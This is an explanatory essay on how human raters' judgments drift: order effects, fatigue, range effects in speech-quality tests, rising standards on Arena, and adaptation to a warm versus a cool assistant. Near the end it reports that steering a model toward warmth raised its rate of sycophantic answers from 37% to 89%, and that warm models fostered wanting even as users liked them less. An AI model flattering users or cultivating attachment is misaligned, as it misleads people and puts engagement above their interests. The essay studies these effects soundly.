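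In practice, a face also receives a number about 1.1 points higher for each additional point of attractiveness. The pull from the number is then 1.1 × 0.21, or 0.23, which almost exactly cancels the push from the face. A small change in the task could therefore make either effect the stronger one. For example, a slider gives the rater a precise number to stay close to, while a yes-or-no question doesn't, which may partly explain Mathur and colleagues' mixed results.

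The results for faces could also come from slow changes in a participant's generosity over the session. Her last rating would then predict her next one, and the formula would give the same pair of opposite effects even if the previous face had no influence. Another experiment counts against this explanation, because when faces alternated with ringtones, the pull from the previous rating remained but the push from the previous item disappeared. Slow changes in generosity should have preserved both.

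### Fatigue, practice and lapses of attention

Contrast and assimilation depend on what the rater has just seen, while fatigue and practice depend on how long she has been working and can make her judgments differ between the beginning and end of a session. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), 908 Americans labeled tweets in batches of 50. They were 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet as hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it as offensive.

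This decline may have occurred because workers became used to harsh language and raised their threshold, or because they became bored and started to choose the answer that needed less thought. Beck and colleagues lean towards fatigue or boredom, partly because the decline did not vary in an interpretable way between five layouts of the task. Their design can't distinguish these explanations, because they randomised the order of tweets only once, so all 15 workers on a batch saw the same order. The fixed order also weakens the evidence that there was any decline. The analysis has 44,550 labels but only 3,000 tweets, each in one fixed position, so a chance surplus of mild tweets late in the batches would look like a change in the workers.

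Fatigue is easier to identify when the items have correct answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined CIFAR-10H, a collection of human labels for small photographs of animals and vehicles. Each of 2,571 people sorted 200 photographs into ten categories, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. The accuracy of 18 people fell by more than 10 percentage points between their first 100 answers and their last 100. Other people stayed accurate on the same photographs, so harder photographs don't explain the declines.

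The timing of the errors varied a lot from person to person. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy for some twenty photographs and then recovered completely. A third improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. A correction that assumes steady fatigue would fit none of them. Contrast is an unlikely cause too, since seeing a good picture of a cat should not make someone label the next picture, of a truck, as a frog.

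Large lapses seem rare in sessions of this length, since only 18 of 2,571 people (less than 1%) had them. But nine of the 18 passed the attention checks, which were obvious questions the organisers included to catch careless workers. The same lapses would be much harder to find in ratings of AI outputs, where there is often no correct answer. A rater who has stopped reading gives scores that no longer depend on quality, which reduces the measured difference between good and bad replies, whereas a stricter rater lowers the scores of both.

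Fatigue can also look like assimilation if tired people repeat the same answer. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, over about ten weeks. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9, while agreement between the students fell from 0.92 to 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers take the longer runs as a sign that the students were labelling with little thought. But shuffling the labels in the finished dataset would give runs of about 1.6, so the increase is modest, and a change in the mix of tweets could explain some of it.

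Practice, by contrast, may weaken the influence of the previous score. In the translation task, this influence on good workers fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they had settled on how to use the slider. Discarding the first few ratings of each session might therefore remove some of the bias, although a larger share of the remaining labels from raters who tire quickly would then be poor.

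### What random order can and cannot fix

Mathur and colleagues recommend shuffling the items separately for each worker. Each item then follows good items for some workers and bad items for others, so averaging the scores tends to cancel the effects. Giving every worker the same shuffled order is not enough. In the translation data, the gap between the scores of translations that followed good ones and those that followed bad ones was 0.18 standard deviations with one worker per translation, and still 0.12 after averaging 15 workers. A shared order is adequate for comparing whole translation systems over many sentences, as long as each system's outputs fall at random places in it. But it leaves the scores of individual sentences biased, and Mathur and colleagues warn against using those scores to train automatic metrics.

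A developer can check how much order matters by having people rate the same items again. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* proposes comparing repeat ratings in the same order with repeat ratings in a new order. If judgments depend on what came before, a person's two ratings of an item should differ more when the order changes.

Random order also protects comparisons between models from slow changes in the rater, provided that every session mixes the models. For example, in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of irritating phrasing in research papers, one annotator called 5.6% of passages from 2026 annoying in a first batch and 10.0% in a second batch labelled on a different day. Because the passages came in random order, the change should have affected all groups of papers about equally. Comparisons between the groups are therefore safer than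 any estimate of the percentage of annoying passages.

The previous reply's effect on a rating can bias a comparison between models when one model's outputs tend to follow another's. Suppose contrast lowers a rating by 0.1 points for each extra point of quality in the previous reply. Models C and D are equally good, but C's replies always follow those of a model with an average quality of 6, and D's follow those of a model with an average of 3. C will score 0.3 points lower than D on average, and adding raters won't remove the gap. Under assimilation, where a better previous reply raises the rating, C would score higher than D.

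A milder version of this can occur even with a proper shuffle. Raters often see every model's reply to one prompt before moving to the next prompt. Within such a set, no model's reply follows another of its own, so the best model's replies always follow those of worse models, and the worst model's replies always follow those of better ones. With two models and the same contrast of 0.1, a true gap of 2 points would be measured as 2.1 on average. The ranking stays correct, but contrast exaggerates the gap, and assimilation would shrink it.

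Some material has a natural order that shuffling would destroy. At WMT, an annual machine translation competition, organisers began asking raters to score sentences in the context of their document, because a translation that is good in isolation may not fit the text around it. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, argues that such changes made the ratings fit the statistical assumptions behind the rankings less well, which put the rankings in doubt. Conversations with an AI assistant raise the same difficulty, since each reply normally follows others from the same model. If a rater scores every turn, one excellent early reply could, through assimilation, raise the scores of several ordinary ones after it.

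If raters judge a new version of a model every week, the developer can't shuffle outputs from all the versions together, because the later ones don't exist yet. A change in ratings from one week to the next could therefore come from the model, the raters' standards, or both. Randomizing the order within each week balances the effects of neighbouring replies, but it doesn't separate these two causes.

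## Why the same output scores lower among better ones

Shuffling evens out the influence of the preceding item, but it doesn't correct for the overall quality of the other items the rater sees. A reply that stands out in a batch of poor ones may look ordinary in a batch of good ones, wherever it falls in the order. The most careful measurements of this effect come from speech synthesis, where researchers routinely ask listeners to rate computer-generated voices on a five-point scale.

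### Removing the worst voices

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started from an earlier test in which 304 listeners rated recordings from 187 systems. Most were programs that produce or convert speech, built over more than a decade, and a few were natural human voices. The researchers ranked the systems by score and repeatedly kept roughly the best half, which gave sets of 93, 46, 23 and 11. They ran a separate test on each set, using 200 new listeners in total, each of whom took part in only one test. The listeners heard recordings from the original test and rated their quality from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good").

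In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any recording from the top 11 systems. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, even though five of the 11 were recordings of real people. The system that came last, an entry from a 2011 competition, lost 1.28 points. A few of the best gained slightly, and the largest gain was 0.15 points, for a professional audiobook reader. This is the range effect, the tendency to spread ratings over the whole scale whatever the range of quality. An earlier review of listening tests called such a scale a "rubber ruler".

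Some of the 1.28-point fall could be due to good luck on the first test. Systems chosen for their high scores will include a few that listeners happened to overrate, and Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the 2011 system was one of them. But each system had 304 ratings in the original test. If single ratings vary by about a point, chance moves an average of 304 by only about 0.06 points. Luck could lift a system into the top 11, but it can't explain much of a fall this large. The biggest falls in the other three tests were between 0.89 and 1.11 points.

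The listeners didn't stretch the scale completely. They still gave more high ratings than low ones in the new tests, although they had never heard the poor systems. They must have brought some standard with them, which may well come from a lifetime of hearing people talk. Raters of AI outputs may have a similar standard for a letter or a recipe, because they have read many written by people, but a weaker one for a forty-page report produced in two minutes.

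Narrowing the range also made more differences between systems detectable. The top 11 systems make 55 pairs, and only two pairs differed significantly in the original ratings. The number rose to 11 in the test of 93 systems, 17 in the test of 46, and 25 in each of the two smallest tests. The smallest tests had somewhat more ratings per system than the original, which would help, but the test of 93 systems had fewer than half as many and still showed more differences. The order of the top 11 in the last test had little in common with their original order (a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 would mean identical), but the systems that swapped places were ones that could not be reliably distinguished in the original test.

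### Adding better ones

As a technology improves, raters also hear outputs better than any they have heard before. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) recreated this situation with systems from the Blizzard Challenge, an annual competition for synthetic voices. They had listeners rate three systems from the 2013 competition, each the best of an older technology, alongside four modern ones. The old systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. They kept their order, as Cooper and Yamagishi note, but the difference between two of them was no longer significant.

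So old systems lose points in both kinds of test, while the differences between them grow in one and shrink in the other. The range half of Parducci's formula shows why. Suppose three systems have true qualities of 4, 5 and 6, and raters place each one by its position between the worst and best systems in the test:

| Systems in the test | Ratings of the three systems | Gap between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
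| Qualities from 0 to 8 | 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Worst removed: 4 to 8 | 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Better ones added: 0 to 12 | 2.3, 2.7, 3.0 | 0.3 |

Real listeners stretch the scale less than this, but the directions of change match those in the two studies. A developer who retires old models and adds new ones does both at once, so the ratings of a model in the middle should fall, while its distance from its neighbours could grow or shrink.

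Nine years passed between the two Blizzard tests, and in that time many listeners must have grown used to better voices on their phones. The lost point may therefore reflect both the four new systems and listeners' higher expectations. In four later experiments, the same researchers found that scores depend on both the worse and the better systems in the test, according to *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from ADAPT, the Irish research centre where two of them work. It is still unclear how much of the lost point the other systems account for.

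The published scores of Tacotron 2, a speech system from 2018, may illustrate this effect. Its creators reported 4.53 out of 5 and described its quality as close to human speech. A 2020 study gave it 4.20, and a 2022 study gave it 3.01. Cooper and Yamagishi, who collected these figures, warn that comparing them directly is not valid because the tests used different listeners, sentences, training data, versions of the system and steps on the rating scale. They mention the decline only as a possible sign that researchers have unintentionally narrowed the range of quality in their tests by comparing new systems with other good ones.

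### When bad cases become rare

Many AI labels are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a reply is harmful, and raters can shift where they draw the line. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 48 students 800 computer-generated faces, one at a time, and asked whether each person was a threat. The faces ranged from not very threatening to very threatening in 60 small steps. For half of the students, 50% of the faces came from the threatening half of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell to 6% between the 200th face and the 351st, and these students began to call faces threatening that they had earlier judged harmless. The line didn't move in the group whose mix stayed constant, so practice and fatigue can't explain the change.

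The same thing happened with material that people had to read and think about. Another 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. The researchers had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical using ratings from an earlier group of 361 people. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant as a remedy for itching when it would really cause itching. When the share of unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

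In a simpler version, people judged whether dots were blue or purple. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, told them to stay consistent, or offered them money to do so. It reversed when blue dots became more common. The researchers tried these variations only with dots, so the results don't show that instructions would also fail for moral judgments. A detailed written policy might keep judgments more consistent than the word "unethical" alone did.

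*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, by Albrecht and Spektor, describes later work that found the effect in judgments of women's body size but not men's. It also reports that the effect shrinks or disappears when the rare category includes more extreme cases than before, as range–frequency theory would predict. A few very dangerous replies in each batch might therefore keep raters from reclassifying the mild ones.

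If raters of AI outputs behave like the students, harm labels will understate progress. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 replies are clearly harmful and 200 are borderline, and raters flag all the clearly harmful replies and 30% of the borderline ones, or 160 in total. Training then cuts the clearly harmful replies to 10, while the number of borderline replies stays the same. By the old standard, raters would now flag 70 replies. If they have started to flag 60% of the borderline replies, they flag 130. The developer sees flagged replies fall by 19% instead of the 56% they would have fallen under the old standard, and training on the new labels pushes the model to avoid borderline replies that raters used to accept.

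The opposite could happen in tests where people try to provoke a model into misbehaving. Harmful replies are common there, so raters might become more lenient, and their labels would not mean the same as labels from ordinary use. Fatigue may also make raters more lenient, as in the tweet study, where workers seemed to flag less hate speech towards the end of a batch. No published study seems to have tracked harm labels on a fixed set of AI outputs as harmful outputs around them became rarer, so we can only guess from studies of faces and research proposals whether the effect exists here and how large it is.

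Whether raters are wrong to shift their standard depends on what they are rating. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a radiologist should not start to find tumours in healthy tissue because tumours have become rare. Helpfulness is perhaps more like ripeness, since users are right to expect more once better assistants exist. The standard for harm should stay fixed, because instructions for making a poison are equally dangerous however well the model behaves the rest of the time.

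### Training in rounds

Developers often collect ratings in rounds. They train a model on one batch of human judgments, use the improved model to write the replies for the next batch, and repeat. Raters who stay for several rounds therefore see steadily better outputs.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes an early case, in which Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Raters chose the better of two replies and said how much better it was. Over the batches, the share of pairs they called "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply, and the share with a clear winner fell. Meta's explanation is that later versions of the model more often produced two equally good replies, which made choosing harder.

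If raters had stretched their answers to fill the scale, they would have kept calling replies "significantly better" about as often as before, but for smaller differences. They used that label less often, so either they kept a fairly stable sense of what a big difference is, or the differences shrank faster than they could adjust. The data can't show which, because Meta was also hiring new raters and moving to longer conversations. They also can't show whether raters became harder to please, since a rater would give the same answer for two equally good replies as for two equally disappointing ones.

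Meta used six rounds for Llama 3 and made the prompts harder as the model improved. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that each round's reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected so far. Meta used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Pooling absolute ratings across rounds would be riskier than pooling comparisons. If a decent reply earned a 4 in the first round and a much better one earned a 4 in the sixth, the reward model would learn that the two are equally good.

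Speech researchers regard such pooling as a mistake. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) states that data from different listening tests cannot be combined, because each score depends on the other systems in its test. The challenge was a competition for programs that predict listeners' scores and so closely resemble reward models. One standard program, trained on the 187-system test, was typically off by about 0.4 points per system when it predicted scores from that same test. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024*, used the same program to predict the scores that Cooper and Yamagishi's listeners had given to the best 46 and the best 23 systems. Its typical errors grew to about 1.0 and 0.8 points respectively. The recordings were no different from those in the original test, so much of the extra error must come from how the new listeners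 used the scale.

The program also ranked the systems less accurately. Its rank correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.75 for the best 46 systems and 0.61 for the best 23. This is weaker evidence of a shift, because systems close in quality are harder to rank anyway. Better programs could still rank them well, and one team reached a correlation of about 0.95 on both sets. *The T05 System for The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024), a report from another successful team, found that training on ratings from a test of only good systems improved the predictions.

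### Votes on models that never changed

Until recently, the argument that people judge AI outputs by a rising standard rested on analogies like these. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured the rise directly, using votes from the comparison site Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. Visitors there write a prompt, read two anonymous replies, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The researchers analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions that their makers had promised not to change or had released for anyone to download.

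When visitors compared the same two unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, with about five months between the average early vote and the average late one. Meanwhile, the models on the site became much better. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet visitors rejected both replies in 19.4% of all votes at the beginning and 20.6% at the end, so the overall share did not reflect this improvement.

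Choices between the replies were steadier. During 2024, when visitors cast 92% of these votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. It had fallen in 2023, when votes were few and most of the models were early ones.

The visitors wrote their own prompts, and if their questions became harder over time, that would also produce more bad replies. Chen, Zheng and Zhu had labels for language, coding, mathematics and seven kinds of difficulty, but not the text of the prompts. Adjusting for these labels barely reduced the rise, to 1.63 points a month, and on easy English prompts it was still 1.30. Unmeasured changes in the prompts could explain the whole trend only if prompts mattered about twelve times as much as the recorded features suggest and the unmeasured features shifted over time in step with the recorded ones. A company could also have changed how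 it ran a supposedly fixed model. Such changes are less likely for models whose replies stayed about the same length, and among those the rise was 1.16 points.

A change in who votes can't explain it either. People who used the site for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers' first votes were also harsher by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived, so they must have picked up the higher standard somewhere else. (The site identifies people by network address, so it will count a few households or offices as one person.) The change was also not momentary contrast, since visitors who had just seen a strong model were no harsher on the next pair than those who had just seen a weak one.

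In the listening tests the best voices lost almost nothing, but on Arena the share of rejections rose about as much for the strongest third of pairs as for the weakest third. This fits a general standard that follows the quality of whatever is available, as in Helson's adaptation level, better than it fits a stretched scale. But the data can't prove that better models caused the rise. The average quality of the models on Arena increased in almost a straight line, so anything else that grew over those months would fit equally well. Visitors may have learned to spot errors they used to miss, or grown tired of the way chatbots write. The release of a new best model didn't have a consistent effect either, since the share of rejections jumped by 5 points when GPT-4o appeared but fell slightly when GPT-4 Turbo did.

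People who study software have long suspected a similar effect outside AI. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen, in *Hedonic Adaptation*, estimates that an unchanged design loses 2–5% of its satisfaction score each year because users get used to better products elsewhere. A design that scored 80 out of 100 would drop to between 76 and 78 after a year. This is a rule of thumb based on his experience, and he says he had no published long-term studies to draw on, so it should not go into a correction formula. Ratings can also rise over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite an online labour market where average feedback rose sharply with no matching rise in quality, and film ratings on Netflix also went up over the years.

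None of these results come from the paid raters whose labels train models. Arena's visitors are volunteers who like comparing chatbots, while paid raters follow written guidelines, which may keep their standards steady or may change between rounds. The Arena votes also end in August 2024, and standards could have risen faster or levelled off since then. A developer could test paid raters fairly cheaply by mixing saved replies from the first round into the last one, but no AI company appears to have published such a test. Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose an experiment that would also identify the cause, in which some people work with stronger AI and others with weaker AI before everyone rates the same saved replies.

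## How liking changes with repeated exposure

Voters on Arena may have become harsher because better models appeared, or because they tired of how chatbots write. Tiring of a style is hedonic adaptation, which can happen without a better alternative. Repetition can also increase liking, through the mere exposure effect. Researchers have measured both effects.

### From lottery winners to long-running surveys

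In 1971, the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied Helson's adaptation level to happiness. They argued that each good event raises the level that feels neutral, so the pleasure fades and people keep needing better events to stay as happy as they were. They called this the hedonic treadmill.

Brickman and two colleagues tested the idea in *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978) by comparing 22 major lottery winners with 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the non-winners and took less pleasure in everyday events. The researchers had expected this because ordinary pleasures would seem small beside the win, and the winners would get used to the new pleasures the money bought.

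In *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) calculated from the study's figures that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group. If happiness follows a bell curve, the average victim was less happy than about 77% of that group. The victims' results therefore don't support the conclusion many psychologists drew from the study, that people adapt to almost anything. To show adaptation, researchers also need to follow the same people before and after an event.

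Surveys have found that adaptation is often partial and depends on the event. Diener and colleagues report that Germans who married were happier for a while and then returned to their earlier level, while widows and widowers took about eight years to recover most of their loss. People who became completely disabled were 1.2 standard deviations less satisfied with life than before, and people with disabilities recovered very little over an average of seven years.

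Researchers still disagree about whether people adapt completely to some events. Clark, Diener and colleagues used twenty years of German data and could not rule out complete adaptation to divorce, widowhood or being laid off. Diener and colleagues list all three as having long-lasting effects. Both can be right, because a small remaining loss is easy to miss statistically. Researchers agree more about long unemployment, to which men in the German data showed little adaptation.

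The type of question matters too. Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, combined 188 publications covering 65,911 people and found that most events had stronger and more consistent effects on how people evaluated their lives than on how they felt from day to day. By analogy, a rater's answer to "how good is this reply?" might drift differently from the answer to "how much did you enjoy it?". However, a marriage is very different from a chatbot's joke, so these results don't show how quickly raters tire of a joke.

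### Songs, stickers and paintings

Experiments on small pleasures are closer to what raters do. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, the source of Lambert's list of three psychological effects, collects four results on a 100-point scale of happiness with the item:

| What people rated | Exposure | Fall in rating |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker they chose and put on an everyday object | 3 days | 4.5 points |
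| Pictures from an image search | six views of 10 seconds | 1.75 to 7.75 points, depending on sentimental value |
| A song | from 10 seconds to one minute into the song | 15 points |
| Paintings | three views of 15 seconds | about 12 points |

Enjoyment of the sticker fell less in three days than enjoyment of the song did in 50 seconds. The comparison is rough because these were different experiments with different people, but other work also suggests that enjoyment fades faster when exposure is concentrated. *Is variety the spice of life* describes an experiment in which people heard 45 seconds of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession and enjoyed it clearly less after only the sixth time. Studies in which people prefer repetition tend to use short episodes with long gaps between them.

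Breaks can restore some of the enjoyment. Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009), in *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, found in six studies that people preferred to watch without advertisements but could enjoy a programme more with them. Their explanation is that viewers gradually adapt to a programme and the interruption disrupts that adaptation.

If the same holds for AI outputs, paid raters may tire of a style sooner than users do. A rater who reads fifty cheerful openings in an afternoon is like the person hearing one song 15 times, while a user who reads one a day is more like the owner of the sticker. The rater's low marks would understate how much users enjoy the style. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes three patterns among people: no decline, a steady decline and a rapid early decline. An average curve may therefore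 describe few individuals.

### When familiarity raises liking

The psychologist Robert Zajonc named the mere-exposure effect in 1968. In an example he cited, a student at Oregon State University attended a course while entirely covered by a black bag. The other students were hostile at first but later became friendly. A 1989 review of the effect drew on about 200 studies.

Many of these studies used material that meant nothing to participants, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read Japanese. An experiment with pictures of invented products is more relevant to ratings. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* reports that each extra exposure to a product's proportions raised their attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. That is about 3 points on a 100-point scale, so five exposures would add roughly as much as the song lost. When the display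 drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain was only 0.03 points.

Mere exposure and hedonic adaptation are compatible if they apply to different starting points. The symbols and invented products were unfamiliar and fairly neutral, so people could come to like them more with familiarity. People already enjoyed the favourite songs and chosen stickers, so their liking had room to fall. An AI assistant can belong to either group. People may like a chatty one immediately and then tire of it, while a curt one may seem cold until they get used to it.

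### Four weeks with a warm or a cool assistant

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* with 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race. Participants talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the same model, which ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had life experiences and showed a personal interest in the user.

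To set the warmth, the researchers used a steering vector. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researcher adds to the numbers at one layer while the model is running:

new numbers = old numbers + λ × steering vector

If one of the old numbers is 0.8 and the vector has 0.3 in the same place, the new number is 1.1 with λ at 1 and 0.65 with λ at −0.5. The rest of the model stays the same. To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues used about 16,000 training examples, each with a warm and a cold reply to the same message. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. The five versions had λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

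The researchers steered the model instead of telling it to be warm, because users can talk a model out of such an instruction. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different style, models that followed written instructions moved by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25. In a separate check, 297 people confirmed that warmth rose steadily with λ and that the replies stayed coherent.

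After every conversation, participants rated the AI from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. Over the month, people with a warm model (λ above 0) rated it 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than people with a cool one (λ below 0) rated theirs. The gap in engagingness narrowed from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, as ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cool ones rose by 0.19.

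The warm models' average lead in helpfulness was 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it did not change significantly over the month. People liked the moderately warm version, with λ at 0.5, more than any other, including the warmest. On this scale, the typical model released in 2025 would have a λ of about 0.28.

### Liking less but wanting more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction people can want something more as they enjoy it less. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking participants every Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Users of warm models were 6 points sadder on average, and sadness rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, slightly faster for the warmer ones. Participants'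 feeling that the AI understood them declined, and did so faster with warmer models.

Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. This looks more like a reaction to parting than a steadily growing attachment. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) reviews opponent-process theory, which predicts such a reaction. In this theory, an opposite feeling follows when a pleasant experience ends, as when a couple part after an early date. Richard Solomon and John Corbit, who proposed the theory in 1974, also held that repetition strengthens this opposite feeling and weakens the original pleasure.

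Other measures also suggest wanting, but with less certainty. After a month with a warm model, people were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future than after a month with a cool one. At the end of the study, 44% of participants gave up their own time to say goodbye to the AI. Those who had used it for a month were about twice as likely to do so as those in a second study who had used it only once, but the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random. People did not say goodbye to warm models significantly more often than to cool ones, partly because they also said goodbye often to the coldest version.

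Liking and wanting moved in the same direction for most participants. Kirk and colleagues classified people by whether each measure rose or fell. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 23% wanted the AI more but liked it less, and 14% liked it more but wanted it less. Liking therefore rose for nearly six in ten people across all the versions. Wanting the AI more while liking it less was more common with warm models, with about one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cool one. This classification counts even a tiny rise or fall, so it may overstate how many people truly changed.

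### Do early ratings overstate lasting approval?

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training "systematically overestimate people's long-term approval" of relationship-seeking behaviour. Their engagingness ratings support this. Warm models had an 11-point advantage after one conversation, almost three times their advantage after four weeks. Early ratings therefore exaggerated the preference for warm models, though these models were still rated higher at the end. How much the exaggeration matters depends on how a reward model uses such differences.

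Dropout can't explain the change. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 (91%) reached the final session, and the dropout rate did not differ between versions. For dropout alone to produce the slopes, people who left the warm group would have had to rate their model about 40 points higher than those who stayed, and people who left the cool group about 40 points lower. The researchers' analysis also followed each person's ratings over time, and adjusting for dropout did not change the results.

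The researchers' decision to pay people to keep talking matters more. Participants earned £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing weeks, and chose their topics from a menu. Outside an experiment, people who are bored with a warm assistant can use it less or switch to another, and someone who talks to it twice a week may tire of it much more slowly. But assigned use kept the bored people in the data. An ordinary product would collect later ratings mainly from people who still liked it, so its average rating could hold steady while many individuals lost interest.

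All five versions came from a single model, Llama-3.1-70B, which is much smaller than the leading models. If it repeated the same jokes and expressions of concern, participants may have tired of the repetition more than the warmth, and a more varied model might have kept its appeal for longer. In the researchers' tests, the rate of sycophantic answers also rose from 37% with strong steering towards coldness to 89% with strong steering towards warmth, so the researchers can't tell from this experiment whether people tired of the friendliness, the agreement or both.

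Scale recalibration is harder to exclude. The two groups' ratings moved in opposite directions, so the change can't be explained by everyone becoming stricter. But each participant used only one version all month. If people come to treat their own assistant as the ordinary case and rate it near the middle, ratings of warm models will fall and ratings of cool ones will rise, even if nobody's enjoyment has changed. Kirk and colleagues argue from the helpfulness ratings that people tired specifically of the pleasant qualities. However, the warm and cool groups gave almost the same helpfulness ratings throughout, so there was no difference for recalibration to reduce.

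A less prominent result gives better evidence. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or political issues. People rated personal conversations 2.6 points more engaging at first, but this lead shrank by 0.22 points a session, which implies a deficit of about 1.6 points by the twentieth. Ratings of their helpfulness also fell by 0.28 points a session relative to political ones. The average deficit in helpfulness was 4.3 points, which implies that the gap grew from about 1.7 points to 7. Recalibration towards the ordinary should shrink gaps, so it can't explain why one gap reversed and the other widened. Something else changed in how people judged these conversations, and ratings of helpfulness can drift too.

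Recalibration remains a possible explanation for the results on warmth itself. Participants could have settled this by trying a warm and a cool version side by side at the end of the month and choosing one. If developers replaced early ratings with a measure of wanting, such as how much users would miss the assistant, the warm models would still score highest. Later feedback can correct for novelty, but which model looks best still depends on the question asked.

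### Three formulas for changing taste

Predicting how such changes would develop requires a formula for taste. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* proposes one for each of three psychological effects. It represents a person's taste as a list of numbers p, one for each feature of the content, and an item as a similar list v. Each number in p is multiplied by the matching number in v, and the rating is the sum of these products plus noise.

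Suppose Ana's taste is 0.2 for warmth and 0.6 for brevity, and she reads a reply with 1 for warmth and 0 for brevity. Ignoring noise, she rates it 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2. Under mere exposure, each item pulls her taste a fixed fraction g of the way towards itself:

new p = p + g × (v − p)

With g at 0.1, her taste for warmth rises from 0.2 to 0.28 after one reply, 0.35 after two and 0.72 after ten. Her taste for brevity falls from 0.6 to 0.21 over the same ten replies, although none of them is terse. This fall follows from the formula, but the experiments on mere exposure don't establish it.

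Hedonic adaptation pulls taste towards a fixed baseline b, whatever the person sees:

new p = p + g × (b − p)

If Ana's baseline taste for warmth is 0.5 and the novelty of a chatty assistant has raised it to 0.9, her taste falls to 0.86, then 0.82, and reaches 0.64 after ten steps. If her taste had started at 0.1, it would rise to 0.14 and then 0.18. This formula can reproduce the pattern in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues if people start with an unusually strong taste for warmth that later fades. Mere exposure alone can't, because it would make people like both warm and cool models more. But under the formula, taste returns to the baseline at the same speed whether Ana uses the assistant every day or never, so it can't explain why concentrated exposure reduces pleasure faster.

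Operant conditioning depends on surprise. The person compares the current rating with an average of past ratings in which recent ones count more:

s = arctan(current rating − average of past ratings)

new p = p + g × |s| × (v − p) after a good surprise

new p = p + g × |s| × (−v − p) after a bad one

The published formula subtracts in the opposite order, which contradicts the paper's explanation. Suppose Ana's taste for warmth is 0.7, so she rates the warm reply 0.7. If her past average is 0.4, the surprise is arctan(0.3), or about 0.29, and her taste rises to about 0.709. If her past average is 1.0, the surprise is equally large but bad, and her taste falls to about 0.650. The bad surprise moves her taste almost six times as far because it pulls towards the opposite of the item, which is much further from her current taste than the item is.

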